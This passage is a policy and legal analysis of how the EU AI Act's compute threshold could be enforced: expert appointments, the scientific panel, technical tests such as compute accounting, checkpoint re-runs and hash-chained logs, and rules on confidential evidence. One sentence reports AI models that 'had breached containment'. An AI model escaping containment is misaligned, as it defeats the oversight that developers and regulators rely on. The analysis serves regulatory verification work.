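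A provider that objects to an expert may send the Commission reasoned observations. The Commission may, but need not, end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria. (The clause refers to observations under paragraph 4, but paragraph 5 provides for them, probably a drafting error.) This test is harder to meet than the "high degree of plausibility" that ByteDance had to show. The regulation does not suspend the evaluation in the meantime. It also does not require the Commission to show the provider the expert's declaration of interests, so the provider may have to rely on public information.

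One reason for such a high bar is that few people are qualified, and a provider could delay an evaluation for months by objecting to each of them. But the regulation already uses a lower standard during an appointment, which the Commission may end if a change in the expert's circumstances casts "serious doubt" on the expert's independence. The same standard would be fairer for objections, and the Commission would still decide whether a doubt was serious.

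### The scientific panel and its alerts

The panel is the Commission's most convenient source of experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members serve renewable two-year terms, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. During their term, they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

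The European Commission asked for expertise in "compute measurements and thresholds" in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). It lists compute measurement among the current panel members' fields and publishes their declarations of interest.

The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can concern a concrete risk at EU level or a model that meets the conditions of Article 51, which include the compute threshold.

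An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. The Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act on it or close it. A request for the Commission to obtain a provider's records needs only a third of the members, or 20. But only the member in charge of the task and two colleagues may read those records, so the other 57 members would have to vote on any resulting alert without having seen them.

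The only alerts Article 92 mentions are those about concrete risks, so after an alert about the threshold, the Office would normally have to request the records before starting an evaluation.

So far, the panel has worked on matters other than training compute. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. At its meeting on 23 November 2026, it planned its first work on evaluations and on several kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The announcement does not mention compute.

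### People who can read the logs

Auditing a large training run requires someone who knows how scheduling software, monitoring tools and training code behave across thousands of chips. Most people learn this at an AI developer, or at a cloud company that also develops models. Stan (2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Christoph thinks the pool of independent evaluators is even smaller. Many of them specialise in testing how models behave, which does not prepare them well to read cluster logs.

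Uuk proposes letting people move straight from developers into evaluation work until 2 August 2028. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. Experts could never have current ties to a provider, and could not take a job with one for 12 months after their evaluation work.

Rules on experts' independence should focus more on future jobs than on past ones. A former job gives an expert knowledge as well as loyalties, while the hope of a future job gives only a reason to please the developer. Yet the final regulation has no rule about what jobs the Commission's experts take later. If the outside experts a provider hires to read the Commission's file join that provider or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation, they and the provider must inform the Commission.

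The Commission could also appoint experts from outside AI companies, such as engineers at public supercomputing centres, who run large clusters of similar chips and keep similar job records. These engineers may know less about how developers train the largest models, so pairing one with a former developer employee would cover more of the necessary knowledge than appointing either alone.

The Commission should be strictest about experts' past ties when it suspects missing or altered records. If an expert miscalculates a total, another engineer can find the mistake by repeating the calculation, but an opinion that a log "looks complete" is harder to check.

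The AI Office is already working on standards for a different group, the outside evaluators that developers hire to test their models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposal to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which invited experts to discuss the proposal, excludes the scientific panel and the experts appointed under Article 92.

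The Office plans another workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, who would have long-term access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for that event asks how to resolve disputes over the scope of the evaluators' work and whether they need cooling-off periods. Unlike an expert who arrives a year later, an embedded evaluator could see which sites were running during training. But embedded evaluators are meant to assess systemic risks, so the terms of their work would have to cover compute records.

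### The authority's expert or the company's

An expert can work for the authority, for the company or for neither.

Article 92 follows the first model, and the panel's help with the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic is a small example of it. The expert can use the Commission's powers to obtain evidence, but the institution accusing the provider also chooses and instructs the expert. The Procedural Regulation does not give the provider a chance to correct a draft of the expert's report, so the provider may not see the report until it receives the preliminary findings.

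The provider can then hire its own experts, and Intel's dispute with the Commission shows that they can help overturn a fine. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker €1.06 billion over rebates to computer manufacturers, relying partly on calculations of whether an equally efficient rival could have matched Intel's prices. Intel's economists contested the inputs, such as the share of a customer's orders that a rival could realistically have won. The General Court found errors in the calculations and annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024.

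Rival experts are good at finding each other's mistakes, but someone still has to choose between them, which took the courts well over a decade in Intel's case. In a compute dispute, the Commission could save time by asking both experts to fill in the same table of inputs. They might agree on the dates and the number of chips, and differ only on utilisation.

### Britain's electricity meter examiners

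Schedule 7 to the Electricity Act 1989, *Use etc. of Electricity Meters* (2022), provides a neutral examiner for a similar problem in Britain, disputed electricity meter readings. Once the customer or the supplier gives notice of a genuine dispute, neither may remove or alter the meter without an examiner's approval until they settle the dispute or the examiner has tested the meter. The examiner determines whether the meter works within the legal margins of error and, if possible, whether it did so during the disputed period.

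The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Electricity meters* describes how electricity meters are currently tested. The Office, a government body, pays the company SGS to employ the examiners. They check the meter in place and then take it to an approved laboratory. The customer and the supplier both receive the written result, called a determination. The test is free, but the supplier may charge for organising it if the meter is accurate. The vast majority of meters tested in 2021 were accurate.

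Either side can use the determination in court, where its findings count as correct unless someone proves otherwise, as the advice site AskCPAG explains. Schedule 7 has a stricter rule for the meter itself. If the meter was operating within the legal margins, the law conclusively presumes that it registered the right amount, so nobody can reopen a bill over an error that small.

The examiner also does not decide what the customer owes. In Northern Ireland, which has its own electricity law, the regulator decides this in billing disputes. The Utility Regulator's *Final Determination* (2025) concerned how much of a disputed bill the supplier Power NI was "entitled to recover". The regulator first sent both sides a draft decision and considered their comments, a step that would also improve evaluations under Article 92.

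The meter system relies on several things that compute disputes lack. An electricity meter can still be tested when a dispute arises, but a training run is already over. A meter measures all the electricity that passes through it, while a log covers only the chips connected to it. Nobody has approved a standard instrument for measuring training compute or set its legal margin of error.

Two of the British rules would still be worth copying. A duty to preserve the evidence once a dispute begins would fill a gap in Article 91, and a conclusive margin would settle cases very close to the threshold. Suppose that the law allowed a 2% error and the monitoring tool in the invented case met that standard. If full recomputation were proved and the remainder counted, the total of 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP would stand and the developer would win, although the true figure could be as high as 1.02 × 10^25. A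 utilisation reading of 50.5% would raise the total to 1.009 × 10^25, and the developer would lose. That would be acceptable for a designation but hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence if the developer faced a fine.

The EU would need new legislation to make an expert's finding binding on the Commission. The Court of Justice has limited the transfer of discretionary powers to outside bodies since its 1958 judgment in Meroni (9/56). A measurement under fixed rules involves little discretion, so a narrow law of this kind would probably be valid.

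### What an expert can decide

An expert can settle most of a dispute over arithmetic, but only part of the other four kinds:

| Dispute | What an expert can establish | What remains for the Commission and the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The number of chips, their speed, the running time and the total | Very little |
| Counting rules | How much compute each possible rule adds or removes | Which rule is right |
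| Which model a run belongs to | Whether the developer built one set of weights from another | What counts as one model in law |
| Incomplete records | Whether the records fit together, and sometimes what is missing | Which side loses if nobody can tell |
| Tampering | Whether someone changed a file, and perhaps when | Whether the company is responsible and acted intentionally |

Experts can easily decide a legal question by accident. An engineer who reports one total for the invented case has to decide whether to count recomputation and, if the remainder went into private synthetic data, whether to count that too. The Commission should therefore ask for all four possible totals: 9.0 × 10^24, 9.96 × 10^24, 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.296 × 10^25 FLOP. If a court later rejected the Commission's counting rule, nobody would have to repeat the expert's evaluation.

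## Technical tests that can settle a disputed figure

To calculate the possible totals, an expert must find out how much of a cluster's work was recomputation, how much the chips repeated after crashes and how much went into something the developer did not declare. Six kinds of test can help. Three use information that developers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers already have, two require copies of the model that the developer saved during training, and one requires logging set up before training began.

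If the whole remainder counts in the hypothetical case, the developer's margin is only 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so a test that starts from the log's total would have to be accurate to about 0.3%.

### Comparing independent estimates

The cheapest test is to divide the larger of the hardware-based and model-based estimates by the smaller.

Erben and colleagues used data from the research institute Epoch AI to compare the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so even a twofold difference is not unusual. These figures do not measure how close either method comes to the true total.

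The ratio in the invented case is 1.44, which is almost exactly average and so gives no reason for suspicion. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That standard would catch gross errors, but a developer that declared 9.0 × 10^24 could have used nearly ten times as much without failing it. They also concede that the comparison cannot detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs.

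The study suggests that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare the geometric mean with the threshold, though its annex recommends the harmonic mean instead. In the invented case, the geometric mean is 1.08 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 1.06 × 10^25, so either would put the model over the threshold. That would be the wrong result if the developer can prove that it used full recomputation. Averaging is reasonable when nobody knows why two estimates differ, but when the cause is known, the difference should be subtracted.

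The model-based formula also has a small known error because it leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in a text. This computation grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 by a detailed one, a difference they put at about 6%. A 6% correction would raise the declaration in the invented case to 9.54 × 10^24 FLOP and account for more than half of the remainder.

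An outsider can also roughly estimate training compute from a model's benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Erben and colleagues suggest using this to spot-check models that are supposedly well below the threshold. But better data and algorithms also raise scores, so a surprisingly high score is a reason to ask for records but cannot replace them.

### Cloud records and energy use

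A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how they were connected. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks would suggest a large training run. The hardware formula converts the rented chip-hours into a compute budget for the customer, given an assumed utilisation. Erben and colleagues point out that this is only an upper bound on the training run's compute, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work.

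An upper bound on training compute can show that a model was below the threshold, but not that it was above. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold takes about 4.6 million chip-hours on the chips in the invented case. Bills for fewer hours than that would be good evidence that the model was below the threshold, if they covered every site. The log shows 7.2 million chip-hours, so the bills would confirm that number but not settle the dispute.

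A developer can spread a run over several cloud companies, so that no single company has a record of the whole run. When a chip runs two programs at once, monitoring tools cannot divide its utilisation between them, so a log may not separate training from other work on the same chips.

Electricity offers another check:

operations ≈ energy used × operations per unit of energy

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* why it is hard to determine how many operations chips perform per unit of energy. The number depends on the numerical precision of the calculations, how much data the chips move in and out of memory, and their clock speed. Raising the clock speed increases power use faster than it increases the number of operations. An investigator who does not know what the chips were doing may therefore get only a list of possible totals, one if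 they were training a model and another if they were serving customers.

The accuracy of the instruments is also a problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia states an accuracy of plus or minus 5% for power readings on two old generations of chips. Nvidia states no accuracy for the total-energy counter on the GA100, the processor in its A100 chip. In the invented case, a 5% error would be about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 16 times the developer's margin.

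Energy records are more useful for finding unreported machines. If each of the 6,000 chips used one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the run would have taken 7.2 million kilowatt-hours. A bill for 10 million kilowatt-hours would mean that something else was running at the site. The investigator could not tell from the bill what that was, or learn anything about a site whose bills they did not have.

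### Accounting for all of a developer's capacity

In compute accounting, an auditor adds up all the work a developer says its chips did and compares the total with what the chips could have done. A hidden training run uses chips, so the declared work should fall short of that capacity. The auditor needs the total number of chip-hours and a description of every large job, and must also check that the descriptions are true. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report on hardware safeguards, give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre for serving customers when it is using the whole data centre to train one model.

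Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the sums. One assumes that the developer used its chips efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × best achievable model utilisation)

The result depends heavily on the last term. In the invented case, the chips ran for 7.2 million hours, and the declaration explains the following:

| Best achievable model utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained |
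|---|---|---|
| 34.7% | 7.2 million | None |
| 40% | 6.25 million | 0.95 million |
| 45% | 5.56 million | 1.64 million |

An inefficient developer therefore looks the same as one with something to hide, unless the auditor knows what utilisation its engineers could have reached.

The auditor can instead estimate the hardware FLOP and limit how much of it recomputation may explain. In the invented case, the whole gap of 3.96 × 10^24 FLOP is unexplained if the auditor makes no allowance for recomputation. Full recomputation adds one third, and allowing for that leaves 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP unexplained.

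The third method compares power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. It could expose a job of the wrong type, but Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to imitate the expected pattern in fewer chip-hours.

Developers could also pad their declared work by claiming to have run a job more often than they did, or by submitting code containing calculations that the chips never performed. An auditor can search for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be harder to deal with.

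Compute accounting works best when the suspected run is large compared with the developer's capacity. If the developer in the invented case had only 6,000 chips, a second run of the same size would be hard to hide. If it had 20,000 chips running all year, the auditor would have to account for about 175 million chip-hours. A 5% error in that total would be about 8.8 million chip-hours, more than the entire disputed run. The method also covers only data centres that the auditor knows about.

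### Re-running samples of the training

Developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of a model partway through training, so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. An auditor can load one checkpoint, train from it with the declared code and data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Baker and colleagues propose doing this for randomly chosen pairs of consecutive checkpoints. The match need not be exact, as long as ordinary variation between chips is small compared with the differences a false declaration would cause. They report that this condition held in some experiments.

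The auditor can also use a program called a profiler to count operations while the code runs. Suppose each training step in the invented case processed 15 million tokens, so the whole run took a million steps. One step requires 9 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1.2 × 10^19 with full recomputation. Sixteen of the original chips could repeat a step in about 25 minutes if they had enough memory for the model. Since the steps are nearly alike, measuring a few would give a good estimate for the whole run.

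The auditor still has to show that the developer used recomputation in the original training run. Matching checkpoints cannot prove this, because recomputation repeats the calculation of intermediate results without changing the model. Time per step is better evidence. At the logged utilisation, a step on 6,000 chips would take about four seconds with full recomputation and three without it. If the job records show a million steps of about four seconds each, the developer's explanation is probably true.

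Random sampling is good at finding widespread fabrication. If the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints and 5% of the intervals between them were false, checking 60 randomly chosen intervals would find at least one false interval about 95% of the time. The checks would take the original cluster nearly three days.

But researchers designed these tests mainly to catch people who claim training they did not do. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold would instead want to hide training, and could cut a stretch out of the middle of its records and present the checkpoints on either side as consecutive. Only one interval would then be false, and 60 samples would have a 6% chance of including it.

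Baker and colleagues discuss a similar trick, in which a developer joins records from different runs. They propose applying tests that need little compute to every interval. One test detects abrupt jumps in the model's parameters, and another checks whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it processed most recently, as models tend to do. The auditor should also check that the first checkpoint is a random starting point and that the last is the released model. If the developer left out a later round of training, the last declared checkpoint will not match the released model.

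A developer might still supply code that loads a prepared answer instead of training, and researchers have tested defences against this only in limited experiments. Re-running the training also cannot reveal how the developer made its training data, so the declared training would reproduce perfectly even if the developer had left out the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

A re-run may be impossible because the developer has kept no checkpoints. The AI Act's documentation rules do not require developers to keep them, and they take up a lot of space. In the invented case, the parameters take up 400 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, and the optimiser's records, which the training software needs to resume, typically take up another 800 gigabytes. A thousand complete checkpoints would take up 1,200 terabytes.

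### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

If two parties run the same training program from the same starting point and end with different models, their results must have diverged at some first step. A referee who finds that step needs to repeat only it to discover who made the error.

The referee can find the first step at which the parties' results diverge by repeated halving. In a run of a million steps, the parties first compare their results at step 500,000. If the results agree, the divergence came later, and if they don't, it came at or before that step. Each round halves the number of steps in question, so 20 rounds are enough to isolate one step in a million, since 2^20 is just over a million.

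*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) applies this idea to the case of a customer who suspects that a company trained its model incorrectly. An auditor repeats the training and saves checkpoints at the same intervals as the company. Each side calculates a hash of every checkpoint, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and combines its hashes in a tree. The two sides compare their trees from the top down to find the first checkpoint on which they differ. A judge with little computing power can then examine the disputed interval. If the company does not reveal a hash in time, it fails the audit.

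*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models. The parties send a batch of hashes in each round instead of strictly halving the disputed range. With 100 intervals per round, three rounds are enough to find the disputed step among a million. The parties repeat only the disputed segments, saving more frequent checkpoints each time, so each party redoes about 1% of the original training. They then narrow the disputed step to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Repeating that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

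The guarantee holds if at least one party is honest. If both are dishonest, the referee will expose one and accept the other's wrong answer.

Two honest parties can get different results from the same calculation because chips round the result of each operation, which makes the order of addition matter. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost in rounding. Adding the small numbers first gives 1.01. Different types of chip divide up the same calculation differently, so their results differ slightly, and these differences grow over a long training run. The parties can then end up with different models, and the search would find a step at which neither did anything wrong.

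Srivastava and colleagues solve this by calculating in higher precision than the model needs and then rounding. Where two chips might round in opposite directions, the company records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. They obtained identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The model in the invented case is about 850 times as large as that language model. A developer that trains in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic for speed would also lose much of that speed by calculating in higher precision.

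Arun and colleagues instead force every chip to add numbers in the same order. This made training a language model with about a billion parameters around 60% slower on an A100. Two or more parties also have to run the program, which at least doubles the computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that the method takes less than ten times the computation of ordinary training, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof.

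Both methods change how the original training runs, so a developer has to adopt them before any dispute begins. Research on the problem continues. *Hawkeye* (2026), cited in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), is about reproducing the variation between chips. Repeating inference, the use of a finished model, is easier than repeating training. Baker and colleagues think that developers can control random variation in inference with little overhead, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) is about checking inference exactly. Such checks could help confirm a declared synthetic data job, because generating text is inference.

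**Using the method on compute totals.** Repeating the entire run in the invented case would take 7.2 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is more than $14 million, which is hard to justify for a dispute over half a percent. The parties could instead narrow the disagreement without retraining the model, by comparing the log's total with the developer's for each half of the run. Recomputation adds the same proportion to every day's work, so it would appear in both halves. If the whole remainder came from a separate job that used the cluster for 3.7 days, the excess would be concentrated in those days, and about six rounds of halving would find the first of them.

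Narrowing can establish whether a computation happened as stated, but not whether the developer hid other runs, because the parties can compare only declared runs.

### Signed counts and tamper-evident logs

Hashes can also protect a log against later changes. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters Tuesday's entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in Wednesday's entry. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry. If the log's keeper sends the latest hash to an outsider every day, even a full rewrite can be detected because the new hashes will not match the outsider's copies.

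A developer could keep a hash-chained log now with ordinary software. It could send the AI Office a 32-byte hash of the log each day, which would reveal nothing about its models, and produce the log itself only if a dispute arose. The hashes would prove that nobody had altered the entries since, but not that the entries were true when written or that the developer had no second log.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* describes a small working example that covers performance measurements on individual chips and links each number by hash to the observation and check behind it. A reader can audit the whole record offline from a single archive. The main tests used two Nvidia cards, so the method is unproven for the logs of a cluster with thousands of chips.

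Chips could record their own activity, which would make false entries harder to create. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a chip with a meter for clock cycles or another measure of activity. A protected part of the chip collects the readings and signs them with a key that only that chip has. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip produced the readings and that nobody has changed them. An attacker might still tamper with the meter, and a developer might report only some of its chips.

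**FLOP receipts.** Adding up the counts of separate chips would not show which of them contributed to a particular model. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip send a log of FLOP along with its data, in effect a receipt for the work behind them. A secure processor next to each chip would keep the log, as follows:

1. When the chip starts, the processor gives it a new identity and sets its count to zero.
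2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its whole log, with a separate count for every chip that has contributed.
3. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.
4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the processor issues a signed certificate with the log.

The separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own count and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data that chips normally exchange.

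A developer could try to evade the compute count by taking a half-trained model out of the cluster and bringing it back as ordinary data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose recording a hash of all incoming data and requiring either an auditor's explanation of where the data came from or a delay of several months.

The certificate would give an upper limit on the compute behind a model, which differs from the European Commission's count. It would include recomputation, so in the invented case it might show 1.296 × 10^25. It could also leave out work whose results no chip sent on, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic data, although the Commission counts discarded samples of private data.

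No large cluster is known to produce FLOP receipts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms are at "low technological readiness" and have no functional prototypes. It adds that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's data passes through a secure processor. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) are confident that some version of these guarantees is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

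Hash-chained logs are the realistic option for the next few years, because new hardware would take years to spread even with a chipmaker's full support. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work until chips with the feature replace older ones in advanced AI development. If the work began in December 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Software that runs in the protected areas of existing processors could arrive sooner, and at least two companies were developing it in 2025 to record how a model was trained.

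### Working through the gap

In the hypothetical case, an expert can avoid relying on the utilisation reading by calculating the count directly from the training instead of subtracting recomputation from the log's total.

Suppose the detailed formula adds 6% for attention, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B, and a few repeated steps confirm the result. Recomputation rises by the same proportion. Suppose also that the job records show 22 hours of work repeated after crashes. That is just under 2% of the run, which is plausible but a little high, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation by about 1% during Llama 3's training.

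| Part of the log's total | Evidence | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that training required | Detailed formula, checked by re-running a few steps | 9.54 × 10^24 |
| Recomputation | Training settings and time per step | 3.18 × 10^24 |
| Work repeated after crashes | Job records | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Total | | 1.296 × 10^25 |

The count is then 9.54 × 10^24, nearly 5% below the threshold. It does not depend on the utilisation reading, so a small error in that reading no longer matters. If the 22 hours had gone into private synthetic data instead, the count would be 9.78 × 10^24 and the developer would still win.

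A hidden job could still change the outcome, but it would now need 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^22. The larger job would take all 6,000 chips nearly two days and would be more likely to leave traces in cloud bills, electricity records or the released model.

### Which test suits which dispute

The tests suit the five kinds of dispute as follows:

| Test | Arithmetic | Counting rules | Which model a run belongs to | Incomplete records | Tampering |
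|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | Finds large errors | No help | No help | Finds only large omissions | Finds only careless changes |
| Cloud and energy records | Check chip-hours | No help | Help if bills or job records separate projects | Can reveal unlisted machines | Reveal conflicts with outside records |
| Compute accounting | Finds large errors | Shows how much recomputation could explain | Shows whether declared jobs explain the chip-hours | Finds large hidden runs at known sites | Finds large false entries |
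| Re-running samples | Measures the work in each step | Measures what recomputation adds | Can link checkpoints to the released model | Can reveal a missing round of training | Can reveal false checkpoints |
| Narrowing to one step | Finds where two calculations diverge | No help | No help | No help with undeclared runs | Shows which party misstated a step |
| Signed counts and chained logs | Replace estimates with measured counts | Give an upper limit that includes recomputation | FLOP receipts would trace contributing chips | Miss chips outside the system | Reveal changes made after signing or chaining |

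## Keeping the evidence confidential while letting the developer answer it

Most of these tests use records that a competitor would want. In the invented case, a rival would learn from the training settings that the developer used 15 trillion tokens for 100 billion parameters, or 150 tokens per parameter. The utilisation readings would show how efficiently the developer's engineers run a cluster. The 7.2 million chip-hours would show roughly what the model cost, which would also interest investors and chip suppliers.

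A log of a whole cluster reveals more than a log of one run. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies also use compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A rival could therefore learn from the cluster's log which ideas the developer was pursuing and how much it spent on each. A log kept by a cloud company may also show other customers' jobs, the company's spare capacity and how often its chips fail.

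The developer wants to keep its records from competitors and thieves, and doing so does not hinder its defence because it already knows what they contain. A cloud company that supplies a log worries instead that the developer accused on the basis of that log will read it. The two may even compete in renting out chips. Protecting the cloud company is harder because the developer has a right to answer the evidence.

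### Professional secrecy

Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, so it also covers records that developers supplied before the Commission could fine them. The Commission's appointed experts must also commit to protecting trade secrets and keep the records secure, and the Commission may dismiss them if they do not.

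Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. This limit applies to every request, unlike the similar one in the Code of Practice. Under it, a developer has a fair argument for removing unrelated projects from a cluster log, but a weak one for withholding the utilisation readings of the disputed run.

The Commission must also delete data once it no longer needs them. It could need them for years if a case goes to court or the Commission reopens it. After deleting a log, it could keep the log's hash, which would let it recognise the original if someone produced it again.

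Article 78 makes an exception for the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive. These include revealing a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest, which could help an employee who leaks a log.

### Marking business secrets

Article 9 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation governs how companies claim confidentiality once the Commission opens fining proceedings. The Commission can require whoever supplied a document to mark the business secrets in it and to name the people or companies that should not see them. It can also set a deadline for justifying each claim, providing a redacted version and briefly describing each redaction. If a company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

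A cloud company should therefore mark its log as confidential column by column, rather than as a whole. It could justify hiding other customers' names and the readings from their jobs, but would struggle to justify hiding the accused developer's own job names and running times, which the developer already knows.

If the Commission disagrees with a confidentiality claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it tells the company that it intends to disclose the information. The company has one week to object. The Commission may then adopt a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything. The second week gives the company time to go to court before disclosure, because a court cannot make a secret confidential again. In AKZO Chemie (53/85), a 1986 competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must have this chance before the Commission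 discloses its secrets to a complainant. A week is long enough to ask for an urgent suspension only if the company's lawyers have prepared for one.

The Future of Life Institute has asked for stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information, but its request concerns the separate draft regulation on AI systems.

### What the provider may see

Under Article 8, a provider that has received the preliminary findings and asks for access to the file gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. The Commission must also give access to the whole unredacted file to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has engaged and named in advance. The terms of disclosure forbid these advisers to share the documents or their contents with anyone who has not signed the terms, including the provider. They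 may use the documents only in that case or in related proceedings under the Act. The Commission decides whether they read the documents electronically or at its premises.

The Commission can withhold all or part of a document even from these outsiders, but only in exceptional circumstances. It must find that the harm to whoever supplied the document would outweigh the document's importance for the defence. A leaked log whose format would identify the employee who exported it might qualify, but an ordinary business secret rarely should, because the terms of disclosure already keep it from the provider. The Commission may also give access to redacted documents instead of the full file to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative work. Providers should watch this second exception more closely, since the Commission could easily argue that giving full access to a log with billions of entries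 is too much work.

Within one week of getting access, the outside lawyers and experts may ask that their client be given a redacted version of another document, or that more outside experts join them. The Commission grants these requests only in exceptional cases, when the access is indispensable to the right to be heard. It first asks whoever supplied the document to agree, and decides itself if they refuse.

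These periods can run past the 21 days that a provider may have to reply. Suppose the experts get access on day 3 and ask on day 10 for a version of the cloud log that their client can read. If the cloud company takes a week to object and the Commission overrules it the same day, the further week's wait ends on day 24. The provider should ask for more time to reply when its experts make the request.

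### When the engineers may not read the log

If the log belongs to the developer, its engineers already have it. The difficulty arises when it belongs to someone else.

Suppose the log in the invented case comes from a cloud company. The developer sees the number of chips, the dates and the average utilisation of 50%. The Commission has redacted the readings for individual chips and the settings of the monitoring software. The developer's engineers know how much recomputation they used, but they cannot check how the cloud company arrived at 50%. An outside expert examines the settings and finds that whenever a chip stopped reporting, the software repeated its last reading. This would have inflated the average if those chips were idle, and the engineers could say at once whether they were. But the expert can hardly ask them about those chips and hours without revealing part of the redacted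 log.

The expert can raise the point with the Commission in a confidential annex. The developer then has to authorise a reply that it cannot read in full, and the Commission has to judge the point without help from the people who know the answer.

A developer can avoid much of this by having its experts question the engineers before opening the file. The terms of disclosure restrict what the experts may tell the engineers, but they don't restrict the engineers' answers. If the experts already have the job list, the training settings and a record of every interruption, they will have fewer questions later. They can also request a version of the log with hourly totals for the developer's own jobs, which would reveal little about the cloud company.

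The terms of disclosure probably cannot be extended to an engineer who works for the developer. Article 8(8) refers to extending them to "specified individuals", which could include an employee, but it applies only to requests under Article 8(6), which can cover only external advisers. The regulation excludes people who work for the provider, or are in a comparable position, on the date of the Commission's decision setting the terms, so an engineer who left the previous year could qualify. That engineer would be one of the few outsiders able to recognise the developer's job names. The cloud company might well object, since the engineer may be tempted to reveal the evidence.

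Outside experts are an adequate substitute for the developer when the dispute is about arithmetic, but a poor one when it is about which model a job belonged to, because a short job name may mean something only to the person who typed it. In those disputes, the Commission should insist that the developer itself receive the names and times of its jobs.

### Expert analysis that stays internal

Article 8(5) excludes from the file "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents" of the Commission, the scientific panel, the AI Board and several other bodies. Competition law has a similar exclusion, which lets officials disagree frankly in drafts. In a compute dispute, however, the panel's analysis may be the main evidence, and the exclusion could keep the developer from seeing it.

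If the preliminary findings cite the panel's analysis, the better reading is that the Commission must disclose it to the developer. Article 8(2) entitles the provider to all documents mentioned in the findings, with only secrets redacted, and recital 4 confirms that the provider should always receive them. Read literally, the exclusion would let the Commission fine a developer based on a calculation that neither the developer nor its outside experts could read. That could still happen if the Commission copied the panel's total into the findings without mentioning the analysis, because Article 8(5) allows the Commission to disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement but does not require it to.

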